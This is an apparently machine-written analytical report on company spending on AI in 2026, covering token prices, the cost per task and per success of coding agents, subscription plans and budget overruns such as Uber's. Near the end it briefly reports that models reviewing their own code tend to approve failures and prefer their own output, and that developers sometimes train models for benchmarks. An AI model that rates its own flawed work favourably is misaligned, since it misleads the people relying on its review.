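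| Top 10 percent | $801 | roughly flat | $80,100 |
| Top 1 percent | $10,199 | up 9% | about $1.02 million |

The median firm spends less per employee than the price of one $19 Copilot seat. It could be buying ordinary chat subscriptions for most of its staff, or coding tools for a few developers. The top firms must be paying for metered usage, because seat subscriptions at ordinary prices would not add up to $10,199 per employee.

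Total spending therefore depends on a small number of buyers. If 1 percent of firms supply 80 percent of a seller's business revenue and cut their spending by a tenth, the seller loses 8 percent of that revenue. The other 99 percent would have to spend 40 percent more to replace it. New customers add little revenue because most start out among the lowest spenders. The share of Ramp's firms that pay for AI rose by one percentage point in October, to 56.8 percent, while total spending grew only 1.65 percent.

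Other records also show that a few customers account for much of the spending. According to Xu, the data company YipitData found that the top 1 percent of Anthropic's customers supplied 46 percent of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to its prospectus. YipitData's 46 percent can differ from Ramp's 80 percent because the two companies count different sets of customers.

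Kharazian describes these large buyers, the top 1 percent, as mostly technology, finance and technical service companies with venture capital backing. In April, Ramp reported that 80 percent of its venture-backed customers paid for AI, compared with 50.4 percent of all its customers. Venture-backed startups spent $76 per employee a month, more than ten times as much as companies owned by private equity firms, according to Xu's account of the October issue. If investors became less willing to fund startups, many of the heaviest AI buyers would have to cut spending at the same time, however useful they found the tools.

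### Engineering teams spend less than in the summer

In November Ramp began breaking down AI spending by department. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Kharazian attributes their large share to coding agents and reports that engineering teams' spending has fallen from its summer highs while their use has continued to rise. This is the most direct evidence in Ramp's data on whether companies are spending more or less on AI coding tools.

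Customer support teams account for much of the growth since the summer. Their share of classified spending rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, possibly because companies were using AI models in customer service chatbots. If the whole gain of 12.5 percentage points came at engineering's expense, engineering's share was about 84.5 percent in June, and its spending in dollars would have fallen by October unless total classified spending grew by about 17 percent. That much growth seems unlikely, because the total barely moved in August and September and rose 1.65 percent in October.

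Spending on coding could therefore have fallen even though total AI spending reached a record high in October. But the department figures are new, and when 1 percent of firms supply most of the money, one or two large companies that launch a support chatbot can add several percentage points to support's share of spending. Engineering budgets also cover more than coding tools. A team that builds an AI feature into its company's product may charge the tokens to engineering, and Ramp's department label doesn't separate those tokens from the ones Claude Code uses.

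Spending can fall while use rises because tokens have become cheaper. The price of a token fell by about 21 percent between late September and late October, judging by spending and volume in Ramp's token sample. Customers had to buy 26 percent more tokens to keep spending the same amount, and they bought 37 percent more, so their spending rose. Engineering teams, by contrast, have evidently not increased their use enough since the summer to offset the lower prices.

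Kharazian presents this as a problem for AI companies, whose investors expect revenue to keep growing. Buyers have less reason to worry, since engineering departments are getting more tokens for less money. Ramp's records don't show whether value per dollar has risen, because they cover bills and token counts but not the software that the teams produced.

Xu also cites a Goldman Sachs report of 25 September, which used data from Anera and the model marketplace OpenRouter to estimate that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since the previous December. Demand for the more profitable frontier models grew only half as fast. Neither figure measures company spending, but together they suggest that much of the growth in use came from cheaper models, which add far less to a company's bill per token.

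### Agents at work, mostly on weekdays

OpenRouter estimates that agents use about 80 percent of tokens. If those agents were working around the clock, token use should be almost as high at weekends as on weekdays. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tested this on the token use of Ramp's business customers. Sunday's share of a week's tokens fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's 6.5 percent share of corporate card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

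Both findings can be true because an agent need not work unattended. If a developer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test on Tuesday morning and reads the result before lunch, all of the agent's tokens fall on a weekday. In Bai and colleagues' measurements, an agent's task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat. At that ratio, agents would use 80 percent of all tokens even if only one request in 300 went to an agent and the rest were chats. A large agent share of tokens is therefore weak evidence of how much work people have handed over completely.

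Agents may also be just as common among Ramp's customers as on OpenRouter. Ramp treats cached tokens, which agents re-read at every step, as a sign of agent use. In its token sample, the average price across OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was 56 cents per million tokens in late October, close to the 51 cents calculated at the start for a cached agent session. Cheap models also lower the average, but a price that low is consistent with a workload made up largely of agents.

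The two companies also have data on different customers. OpenRouter records requests from anyone who uses its marketplace to reach a model, while Ramp's data cover US businesses that have connected their AI accounts to its product. An independent programmer who runs agents through OpenRouter is therefore counted in its total but not in Ramp's.

Stevens's test limits the possible amount of unattended work but doesn't rule it out. An agent that ran evenly through the week would use one seventh of its tokens, or 14.3 percent, on Sunday. If all other use stopped on Sundays, round-the-clock agents could account for at most 44 percent of tokens in the third quarter of 2026 (Sunday's 6.3 percent share divided by 14.3 percent) and 69 percent in late 2025. Some people work on Sundays, so the real shares were lower.

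Token use on Sundays may have risen even though its share of the weekly total fell from 9.8 to 6.3 percent. That would have happened if total weekly use grew by more than 56 percent between the two quarters, and Goldman's 18-fold estimate for total demand suggests that it grew by much more. The share may have fallen because many companies started using agents on their staff's existing Monday-to-Friday schedule.

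Some automated work would also follow a weekday pattern even if nobody supervised it. An agent that checks every code change runs when developers submit changes, and one that answers customer emails is busiest when customers write. The data therefore support Stevens's claim that people trigger most AI use during the week better than the claim that they supervise it.

### What the payment records leave out

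Ramp says its customers grow faster and are more open to new technology than the average US business, and are larger than most. Software startups make up less than a tenth of its active customers, which also include construction firms, dentists and schools. In March 2026, 50.4 percent of Ramp's firms paid for AI, while the US Census Bureau's survey found that 18.9 percent of businesses used it. Part of the gap is due to Ramp's mix of customers. Another part is due to method, because the Census Bureau asks whether a business uses AI in any of its functions, while Ramp looks for a payment.

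Ramp's records miss free tools and any subscriptions employees buy with their own money. They also miss part of what the largest companies spend. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service can receive a single cloud bill, and Ramp can pick out the AI portion only if the bill lists it separately. Many large companies pay their bills without using Ramp. The index also excludes firms abroad.

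Payment dates can also mislead. If a company pays in September for tokens it used in August, the spending shows up a month late. According to *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, the average AI contract reached $1 million in 2026, and paying for one all at once can make a firm's spending look unusually high that month and unusually low in the months after.

The series ends in October, and holidays in November and December have lowered AI spending before. A drop in those months would therefore be weak evidence that companies were losing interest. Comparing the same month across years would remove the holiday effect, but it would also hide any change within the year, including the stall after July.

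Ramp's sample seems to have missed some of the growth during that stall. SaaStr estimates that Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 3 to 4 percent a month in August and September. Consumers, foreign customers and companies that buy through cloud services probably increased their spending while Ramp's customers held theirs steady.

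## What a token and a finished task cost over time

Tokens became cheaper during 2026, but some coding tasks became more expensive to run. Both can happen at once because people use "price" to mean four different quantities, which change at different rates.

| Price | What it measures | Latest movement |
|---|---|---|
| List price | The rate a seller publishes per million tokens | Cuts of 20 to 80 percent on some models in 2026 |
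| Effective price | Dollars paid divided by tokens used | By late October, about half its March 2026 peak |
| Quality-constant price | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) | Falling about 13-fold a year |
| Cost per task | What the model charges for one attempt at a job | 18 cents to $44 in November 2026, depending on the model and its settings |

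### List prices

OpenAI made the deepest cut. Roytburg reports that it had lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its low-cost models, by 80 percent since launch, to below the price of some Chinese open models. Anthropic cut less. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to a post on the programmers' site DEV Community (2026). Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September at $4 and $20, according to Morph's *Best AI Model for Coding (September 2026)* (2026). The more expensive Fable line also became a fifth cheaper with version 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that customers can also run Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the speed for $16 and $80, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 at ordinary speed.

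The cost of work can change much more than list prices do. Opus 4.8 had the same list price as Opus 4.7 but used 35 percent fewer output tokens per task in a test of professional work, according to DEV Community. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic cut list prices by 20 percent and halved the share of the input price that it charges for re-reading stored text. The 50-step session priced earlier would cost $3.03 at Opus 4.8's list prices and the usual caching rates. On Opus 5.5 it costs $1.76, or 42 percent less.

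### What customers pay per token

The effective price reflects all of these changes and customers' choice of model. In Ramp's payment data, it peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and fell 41 percent, to 68 cents, by early September. Kharazian reported a 21 percent fall for October, after which Ramp's customers were paying about 56 cents per million for OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens.

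In early September, according to Roytburg, customers paid OpenAI 48 cents per million tokens, down 38 percent since 1 August, and Anthropic 90 cents, down 22 percent. Roytburg ties an earlier spike in Anthropic's price to the launch of Fable 5 in March, but DEV Community dates that launch to 9 June, so something else must have caused the March spike.

The decline looks steeper measured from the March peak than over a full year. Menlo Ventures' figures, as Yue reports them, put the average price of open models (whose weights anyone can download) at 13 cents per million tokens in September 2026, about a third of the price a year earlier. Closed models averaged about 70 cents. Menlo's figures for shares of tokens and dollars in September 2025 imply that closed models then averaged about 75 cents, though because the shares are rounded, the average could have been anywhere from about 65 to 90.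 Buyers of closed models paid roughly the same per token as a year before, despite the price cuts, probably because many had moved to more capable and expensive models.

### How the choice of model moves the average

Customers can lower the average price by switching models, even if no seller changes a rate. In early September, frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol (an OpenAI model) processed 45 percent of the tokens in Ramp's data, down from a peak of 53 percent in August. They took 67.7 percent of September's spending. If both shares describe the same period, a million frontier tokens cost about $1.02 and a million others about 40 cents:

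frontier price = 0.677 × $0.68 ÷ 0.45 = $1.02

other price = 0.323 × $0.68 ÷ 0.55 = $0.40

At those prices, a fall in the frontier share from 53 to 45 percent lowers the average from 73 cents to 68. The average actually fell much more over those weeks. The sellers' percentage declines imply that on 1 August customers paid OpenAI about 77 cents and Anthropic about $1.15, which averages about 96 cents if the two processed similar numbers of tokens. The shift away from frontier models would then explain about a fifth of the drop to 68 cents. Lower rates, more caching and cheaper choices within each group must account for the rest.

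Some businesses have told Ramp that they now set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) cites Ramp data showing that Fable 5 had never accounted for more than about 11 percent of spending on Anthropic's tools. Miles Clements of Accel, an investment firm and large backer of Anthropic, said that most people don't need the most advanced models.

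In October, by contrast, frontier models' share of spending rose to 69.5 percent while the average price fell by a fifth, so a shift to cheaper models probably did not cause the fall. A likelier cause is Opus 5.5, which went on sale in late September with cheaper re-reading.

Open models lower the average token price further. According to Menlo, their share of the tokens American companies use rose from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. At September's prices, the average was about 59 cents per million tokens. If open models' share of tokens had stayed at 11 percent, it would have been about 64 cents.

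Other customers can cancel out that effect by switching to more expensive models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers the traffic that software applications send to AI models through Vercel's service. Open models' share of those tokens rose from 11 percent in April to 29 percent in June, but they accounted for under 4 percent of spending. Despite this shift to cheaper models, the average price per token rose almost 20 percent in May and stayed flat in June. The average price of a closed-model token on Vercel must therefore have risen by roughly 40 percent in two months.

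### The price of a fixed level of performance

The average token in October 2026 came from a better model than the average token in October 2025, but the effective price doesn't reflect that improvement. The quality-constant price does, because it tracks the cost of a fixed level of quality. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and found the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date.

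One of their examples is a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. Across all five benchmarks, the price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

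The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye find that it falls 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that sellers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Prices also fell faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, than in games, at 7- to 10-fold.

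Other estimates of the annual decline are well above and below 13-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found declines of 5- to 10-fold a year on benchmarks that include software engineering. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the expected cost of one correct answer, which they call the cost-of-pass, fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the latest annual decline at about 30-fold, based on the measured cost of whole tasks.

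Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks include no coding, but coding tests that the company Artificial Analysis ran in autumn 2026 allow a rough check. GPT-6 Astra, on sale by September, scored 53 points at $7.63 a task. The later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 at $1.51, about a fifth of the cost. This comparison favors the newer model, because GPT-6 Astra might have scored close to 53 for less on a lower setting, but the direction of the change matches Epoch AI's finding.

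Few companies see a 13-fold fall in their bills. At its March-to-October pace, Ramp's effective price would fall only about 3.4-fold in a year. Customers have used much of the improvement to get better models and run longer tasks. A company still doing last year's tasks at last year's quality would have saved far more.

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors pay for part of the decline because AI companies sell at a loss. The effect looks small for Anthropic, at least. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, so prices about 3 percent higher would have covered the loss if customers had bought the same amount.

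### Why a task can cost more when tokens cost less

Artificial Analysis measures what each attempt costs when coding agents work on 322 tasks from three benchmarks. In FrontierCode, agents change real open-source projects and are graded on whether a maintainer (the person who runs the project) would accept the change. In Terminal-Bench, they do jobs through typed commands, and in SWE-Atlas, they answer questions about how a codebase works. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that each agent tries every task three times and that the three benchmarks count equally in the final score. The cost is what a customer on metered billing would pay, given the model's typical rate of caching, and differs from what customers with seat subscriptions pay.

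The table gives selected results from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex*. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons, and the last column is the cost divided by the tokens.

| Model and effort | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 52 | 6.7 million | $11.70 | $1.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 56 | 24.0 million | $44.22 | $1.84 |
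| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 58 | 5.1 million | $7.51 | $1.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | 53 | 1.9 million | $2.89 | $1.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | 15.9 million | $12.61 | $0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 53 | 3.5 million | $7.63 | $2.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 53 | 4.7 million | $5.12 | $1.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 52 | 4.3 million | $1.51 | $0.35 |

Anthropic cut the list price of Fable by a fifth between versions 5.1 and 5.2, but the cost per task at maximum effort nearly quadrupled, mainly because version 5.2 used 3.6 times as many tokens. The average price per token also rose slightly, probably because a larger share of the tokens were text the model wrote, which costs more than text it reads.

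At medium effort, the same new model beat the old one's score at a quarter of the cost. Going from medium to high effort added five points and $4.62 a task. Extra high effort doubled the cost to $15.47 a task and scored no better, and maximum effort cost almost six times as much as high effort for a slightly lower score. Fable 5.2 was also expensive outside coding. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that it averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes a task on Artificial Analysis' general index and wrote almost four times as much as the median model.

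A longer run costs more because the agent sends the conversation again at every step. Artificial Analysis counted 94.7 turns per task for Claude Code running Fable 5.2 at extra-high effort, and 51 for Codex running GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The Claude runs cost three times as much. That gap splits into three factors:

cost ratio = 1.86 (turns) × 1.12 (tokens per turn) × 1.45 (price per token) = 3.0

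The number of turns therefore made the largest difference, and more than 90 percent of the input in both cases was cached text.

A model with a higher list price can cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens. Fable 5.2's list price per token is twice that of Opus 5.5, but at high effort it matched the score of Opus 5.5 at maximum effort while using a third of the tokens and costing 40 percent less. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, used 35 percent more tokens than GPT-6 Astra at the same setting but cost a third less per task because its tokens were half the price.

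The program that runs the model also affects the result. The open model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 39 inside Claude Code and 28 inside Codex, at almost the same cost. These figures are averages, and single runs vary, as Bai and colleagues found when they repeated runs.

Artificial Analysis's mid-2026 figures for coding agents are not directly comparable with its later ones, because in between it replaced some of the tasks with harder ones and changed how it calculates cost. The website Amplifying quotes the mid-year figures for Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which are $4.62 a task and a score of 77.2. The later figures for Opus 5.5 are $12.61 and 58. Because of those changes, the difference does not show that coding agents got worse and almost three times as expensive.

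### The cost of a successful task

A failed attempt also costs money, and so does finding out that it failed. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *k* and a share *p* of attempts succeed, then:

cost per success = (*a* + *k*) ÷ *p*

A new model from Amazon shows how much the cost of a success depends on *k*. The newsletter The Rundown AI reported in December 2026 that Ergo, whose weights anyone can download, passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent and cost ten times as much. If an Opus attempt costs 1 unit, an Ergo attempt costs 0.1. With free checking, an Opus success costs 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18 units and an Ergo success costs 0.1 ÷ 0.65 = 0.15, so the Opus success costs about 7.6 times as much.

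Ergo needs more attempts, however, and someone has to check each one. A success takes 1.54 attempts on average with Ergo and 1.18 with Opus, so Ergo requires 0.36 more checks per success. Ergo saves 1.02 units per success before checking, so Opus becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about 2.8 units.

The break-even point depends on the size of the task. If an Opus attempt costs $12.61, as in Artificial Analysis' tests, Opus and Ergo break even when checking each attempt costs about $36, or 24 minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour. For a small repair that costs $1.76 on Opus, they break even at about $5, or just over three minutes. Many code reviews take longer than that. If the developer spends 20 minutes ($30) checking each attempt at the small repair, a successful repair costs $37 with Opus and $46 with Ergo.

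The calculation assumes that a check costs the same for both models and catches every failure, and that a failed attempt does no damage. It also assumes that Amazon's pass rates are accurate, and the break-even point is sensitive to them. If Ergo passed 55 percent of a company's own tasks and Opus still passed 85 percent, Opus would become cheaper once a check cost about 1.6 units.

The weakest assumption is that every retry has the same chance of success. Some problems are too hard for a model, like the 100 that every model failed in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Suppose Ergo solves the same 65 of every 100 tasks however often it tries, while Opus solves those 65 and 20 more. Retrying Ergo would not help, but a company could send every task to Ergo first and pass the 35 failures to Opus. For 100 tasks, this costs 45 units and needs 135 checks, while using Opus alone costs 100 units and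 needs 100 checks. Both routes finish 85 tasks, and starting with Ergo is cheaper if a check costs less than about 1.6 units.

The same formula changes the ranking of the models that Artificial Analysis tested. The next table treats each score as a success rate. This slightly overstates the cost per success, because an acceptable change in FrontierCode can earn as little as 70 percent of the marks.

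| Model and effort | Cost per success, free checking | Cost per success, $30 per check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, max | $0.73 | $116 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | $2.90 | $61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | $5.45 | $62 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | $9.66 | $66 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | $12.95 | $65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | $21.74 | $73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | $78.96 | $133 |

If checking is free, GPT-6 Luna is by far the cheapest, although it scored only 26. If a developer has to check every attempt, it is almost twice as expensive as GPT-6.1 Sol. The five models in the middle of the table cost $3 to $22 per success without checking, and with checking their costs are within about $13 of one another.

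### Whether benchmark scores measure useful work

All of these prices per success depend on a benchmark's definition of success. Epoch AI tested how well benchmarks represent real work by giving models jobs that its own staff do. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The graders applied the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

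Epoch AI ran the test again with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. A buyer who compared prices per benchmark point would have missed this 17-point difference in the quality of the work.

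Cost per success can't be calculated for these tasks because the success rate is zero. The models produced drafts, and the value of a draft depends on how long a person needs to finish it. If a report takes six hours by hand and two hours to finish from a draft, the draft saves $360 at $90 an hour, and it hardly matters whether the model cost $3 or $44. If finishing the draft also takes six hours, the company gains nothing. We can't tell from a score of 82 percent which case applies, since the missing 18 percent may be the hardest part.

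Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks overstate models' abilities. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than what people can do, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Training for the test also affects the quality-constant price. If GPT-5.6 Luna's developers trained it on questions like those in GPQA Diamond, it could match o3 on that benchmark and still do worse at other work, and the 725-fold fall in price would overstate how much cheaper useful work had become.

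Epoch AI's tasks are few, and most are research, writing and design, so they provide little direct evidence about programming. Artificial Analysis' results show a similar gap within coding. On Terminal-Bench, which grades attempts with automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort scored 66 and Fable 5.2 at high effort scored 64. On FrontierCode, which measures whether a maintainer would merge the change, Sonnet scored 39 and Fable 49. A company that judged the two models by the automatic tests would rate them about equal, but its reviewers would reject more of Sonnet's code.

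If a company tries to save on checking by having a model review its own code, the model may approve failures that a developer would have caught. Hong found that the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

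## What developers and companies pay, and how budgets were overrun

Developers who buy a coding agent for themselves usually pay a flat monthly fee, and those who use it heavily reach a limit and have to wait or pay extra. Companies increasingly pay for each token, so heavy use raises their bill. In 2026, several companies spent a year's budget within months.

### Personal plans

The table gives monthly US prices and allowances in November 2026. Most come from the sellers' own pages (Anthropic's, GitHub's, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and Cursor's *Models & Pricing*). Cursor's plans also cover the chatbot Grok and the social network X.

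| Plan | Price per month | What the fee includes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | A base allowance, with five-hour and weekly limits |
| Claude Max | $100 | 5 times Pro's allowance |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | 10 times Pro's weekly allowance, with no five-hour limit for verified accounts |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra per five hours, with a weekly limit |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Larger allowances, with no five-hour limit |
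| Copilot Pro | $10 | $15 of metered use |
| Copilot Pro+ | $39 | $70 of metered use |
| Copilot Max | $100 | $200 of metered use |
| Cursor Plus | $8 | A base allowance, for Cursor's own models only |
| Cursor Premium | $30 | 4 times the Plus allowance |
| Cursor Super | $100 | 15 times the Plus allowance |
| Cursor Ultra | $200 | 50 times the Plus allowance |

Claude's weekly allowance rises in proportion to price, so a Max subscriber gets no more weekly use per dollar than a Pro subscriber. The Ultra plan was called Max 20x until 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), although its weekly allowance is only 10 times Pro's. Cursor's top plan gives twice as much use per dollar as its cheapest one, because it costs 25 times as much and includes 50 times the use.

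It is hard to predict how much work an allowance will cover. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* gives a range of 5 to 45 messages because a message can lead to anything from a one-line fix to a long run. Morph's *Codex pricing* cites a Plus subscriber who used up a five-hour allowance in two short turns on a 165-line change. Limits also vary by model. For example, Claude Pro subscribers must pay extra to use Fable, and Max and Ultra subscribers can use only half their weekly allowance on it.

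Subscribers who reach a limit can wait or pay by the token. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, further requests cost the standard API rates, up to a monthly cap the subscriber sets. Taking a break also becomes more expensive, because Anthropic keeps a subscriber's stored text for only five minutes once they are using paid credits, instead of an hour.

### What the same work would cost by the token

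Morph, which sells software for coding agents, estimates that fixing a small bug costs 15 cents in tokens on GPT-6 Sol and restructuring several files costs 90 cents. On GPT-6 Astra, the same jobs cost 75 cents and $4.50. At those prices, a $20 Plus subscription pays for itself after 22 to 133 jobs a month on Sol, or 4 to 27 on Astra.

Longer sessions reach that point sooner. Morph assumes that a job reads at most 300,000 tokens, while the 50-step session priced earlier reads 3.45 million and costs $1.76 on Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, $20 buys 11 sessions and $200 buys about 114, or five every working day. CloudZero's *Claude Code pricing* puts the cost of a serious session at $5 to $15 and estimates that heavy users would pay $250 to $700 or more a month at per-token prices. CloudZero sells software for managing such costs. If its estimate is right, the $200 plan saves these users 20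 to 70 percent.

GitHub states its allowances in dollars, so its discount is easier to check. A dollar buys $1.50 of metered use on Copilot Pro, $1.79 on Pro+ and $2 on Max. GitHub (2026) guarantees only the credits equal to the subscription price. It calls the rest a "flex allotment", which it can change as model prices and efficiency change. A Max subscriber's $100 could therefore buy half as much use without any change in the plan's price.

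Anthropic offers a further discount to people who build their own agents. Since October, Max and Ultra subscriptions have included monthly API credits equal to their fees, $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra. A subscriber who uses all the credits gets the full fee back in metered tokens, in addition to the ordinary allowance.

### Whether the sellers lose money on heavy users

A seller doesn't necessarily lose money by charging less than the list price, because that price includes its margin. Light users also pay for part of what heavy users consume. Suppose ten people pay $200 each, nine of them use $100 of tokens at list prices and the tenth uses $1,000. The seller collects $2,000 for $1,900 of tokens, even though the tenth subscriber uses tokens worth five times the subscription price.

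The larger estimates of subsidy concern scripts that run Claude without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic planned to exclude these scripts from subscription allowances on 15 June 2026 and instead give subscribers a credit equal to their fee. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, estimated without Anthropic's cost data that the existing arrangement subsidised scripts 15- to 30-fold and that the change would raise heavy users' costs 5- to 10-fold. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, the company paused the change on the day it was due, so scripts still draw on the subscription.

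Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, argues that sellers subsidise tokens in general and may raise prices later, but gives no figures. Anthropic had a small operating loss in the third quarter, but it may still have lost money on its heaviest subscribers, since profits from customers who pay by usage could have offset those losses.

Sellers have found flat-rate plans hard to sustain. GitHub stopped accepting new Copilot Pro and Pro+ subscribers on 20 April, six weeks before it introduced metered billing. OpenAI closed its $200 plan to new subscribers on 10 September, according to Morph, and later reopened it with a smaller allowance. It had told existing subscribers that their allowance would shrink, but it cancelled the cut and doubled the smaller allowance to match the old one.

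Competition seems to have forced that reversal. 凤凰网's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026), a Chinese report, says OpenAI's increase came the day before Anthropic dropped its five-hour limit for Ultra, and describes both as moves to win and keep users. It also says the $200 plan's allowance doubled, but according to OpenAI's page, subscribers who already had the larger allowance got nothing extra.

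### Which customers metered billing made pay more

Cursor made the change early, in June 2025, when it stopped counting requests on its $20 plan and began limiting computing use instead. The company explained that its hardest requests cost ten times as much as simple ones (Willison, *Cursor*). People with long, difficult tasks therefore lost the most. New subscribers in late 2026 get no allowance for other companies' models. A developer on the $30 plan who runs one 50-step session on Opus 5.5 every working day pays about $67 a month, including $37 for tokens.

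Cursor charges teams an additional 25 cents per million tokens when they use models such as Opus. The fee is small beside the $4 list price, but it also applies to cached text, which makes up most of an agent's input. It adds 87 cents to the $1.76 session, raising the cost by about half.

Anthropic moved its large customers to metered billing in 2026. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*, reported that the new contracts charged $20 a month for a Claude Code seat, billed all use separately and required a monthly spending commitment. Anthropic now sells a single type of Enterprise seat, which includes no usage, and moves older contracts to it at renewal. The month in which a company's bill can jump therefore depends on its renewal date.

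Only companies with 150 or fewer users can choose Claude's Team plan instead of paying for usage on an Enterprise plan. Runbear's *Claude Enterprise pricing mid market* (2026) lists the Team plan for 2 to 150 people, with premium seats that cost $100 to $125 a month and include usage. A developer with $200 of monthly use costs $220 on an Enterprise seat, about twice as much as on a premium Team seat, provided the same work fits within the Team seat's allowance.

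Metered billing can also lower a bill. GitHub's new "Copilot access" has no seat fee for users with a GitHub Enterprise Cloud licence, and bills all their metered use. A Copilot Enterprise seat costs $39 and includes $39 of credits, which the company pools. If 100 developers use $1,500 of credits, the company pays $1,500 with Copilot access and $3,900 with seats. If they use $6,000, it pays $6,000 either way, so seats make the minimum bill more predictable but don't save money.

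### Ordinary bills and very large ones

Companies' average costs for Claude Code more than doubled in about a year, according to Anthropic's published figures. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave Claude Code's average cost as $6 per developer per day and about $50 to $60 a month. By the summer of 2026, the averages were $13 per active day and $150 to $250 a month.

The daily cost slightly more than doubled, while the monthly cost rose about 3.6-fold if it typically went from $55 to $200. The difference implies that developers also used the tool on more days, about 15 a month instead of 9. Nine in ten users still cost less than $30 on an active day.

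Interviews show a much wider range. Gergely spoke to people at 15 companies in spring 2026 for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports on conversations with more than 50 companies. The table converts some of their figures to a month of 21 working days.

| Company | Cost per developer per month |
|---|---|
| Travel technology company with 800 engineers | at most about $1,000 on average |
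| AI startup with seven developers | about $3,000 on average |
| Infrastructure company, heaviest users | up to about $4,300 |
| Fintech company, heaviest users | about $10,500 |

The first figure is the travel company's entire AI spending, a little under $10 million a year, divided by its number of engineers, so it is an upper limit. The startup's cost had risen from $200 per developer six months earlier. By contrast, a games studio with about 5,000 staff had not introduced Claude Code because managers considered $200 a month too expensive.

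Mistakes and poorly chosen settings can produce a large bill even when little work is done. At the infrastructure company, one person spent about $10,000 in a week because of a caching mistake. The 50-step session costs eight times as much without caching. A director at another company said staff were using the most expensive effort setting for trivial tasks.

Companies told Gergely that Cursor began to negotiate discounts once they had spent more than $1 million, but that Anthropic gave none even to customers spending over $5 million a year. Anthropic's plan table now lists "tiered incentives on committed spend" for companies that buy through its sales team.

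### Uber's budget

Uber had the best-known overrun. Ramp says the company used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Huang and colleagues say, more narrowly, that it was the annual budget for Claude Code and Codex. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month and considers requests for more case by case. Landymore credits news of the limit to a 2 June TechCrunch report.

The best-documented part of the story is the doubt that Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, expressed on the podcast *Rapid Response*. According to Ramp, he said it was hard to link rising spending on Claude to rising value for customers, such as more useful features. Landymore recasts this as a statement that AI was not producing clear productivity gains for its cost. But Macdonald's point was that a benefit was hard to trace, and Uber may have had one that it hadn't managed to measure.

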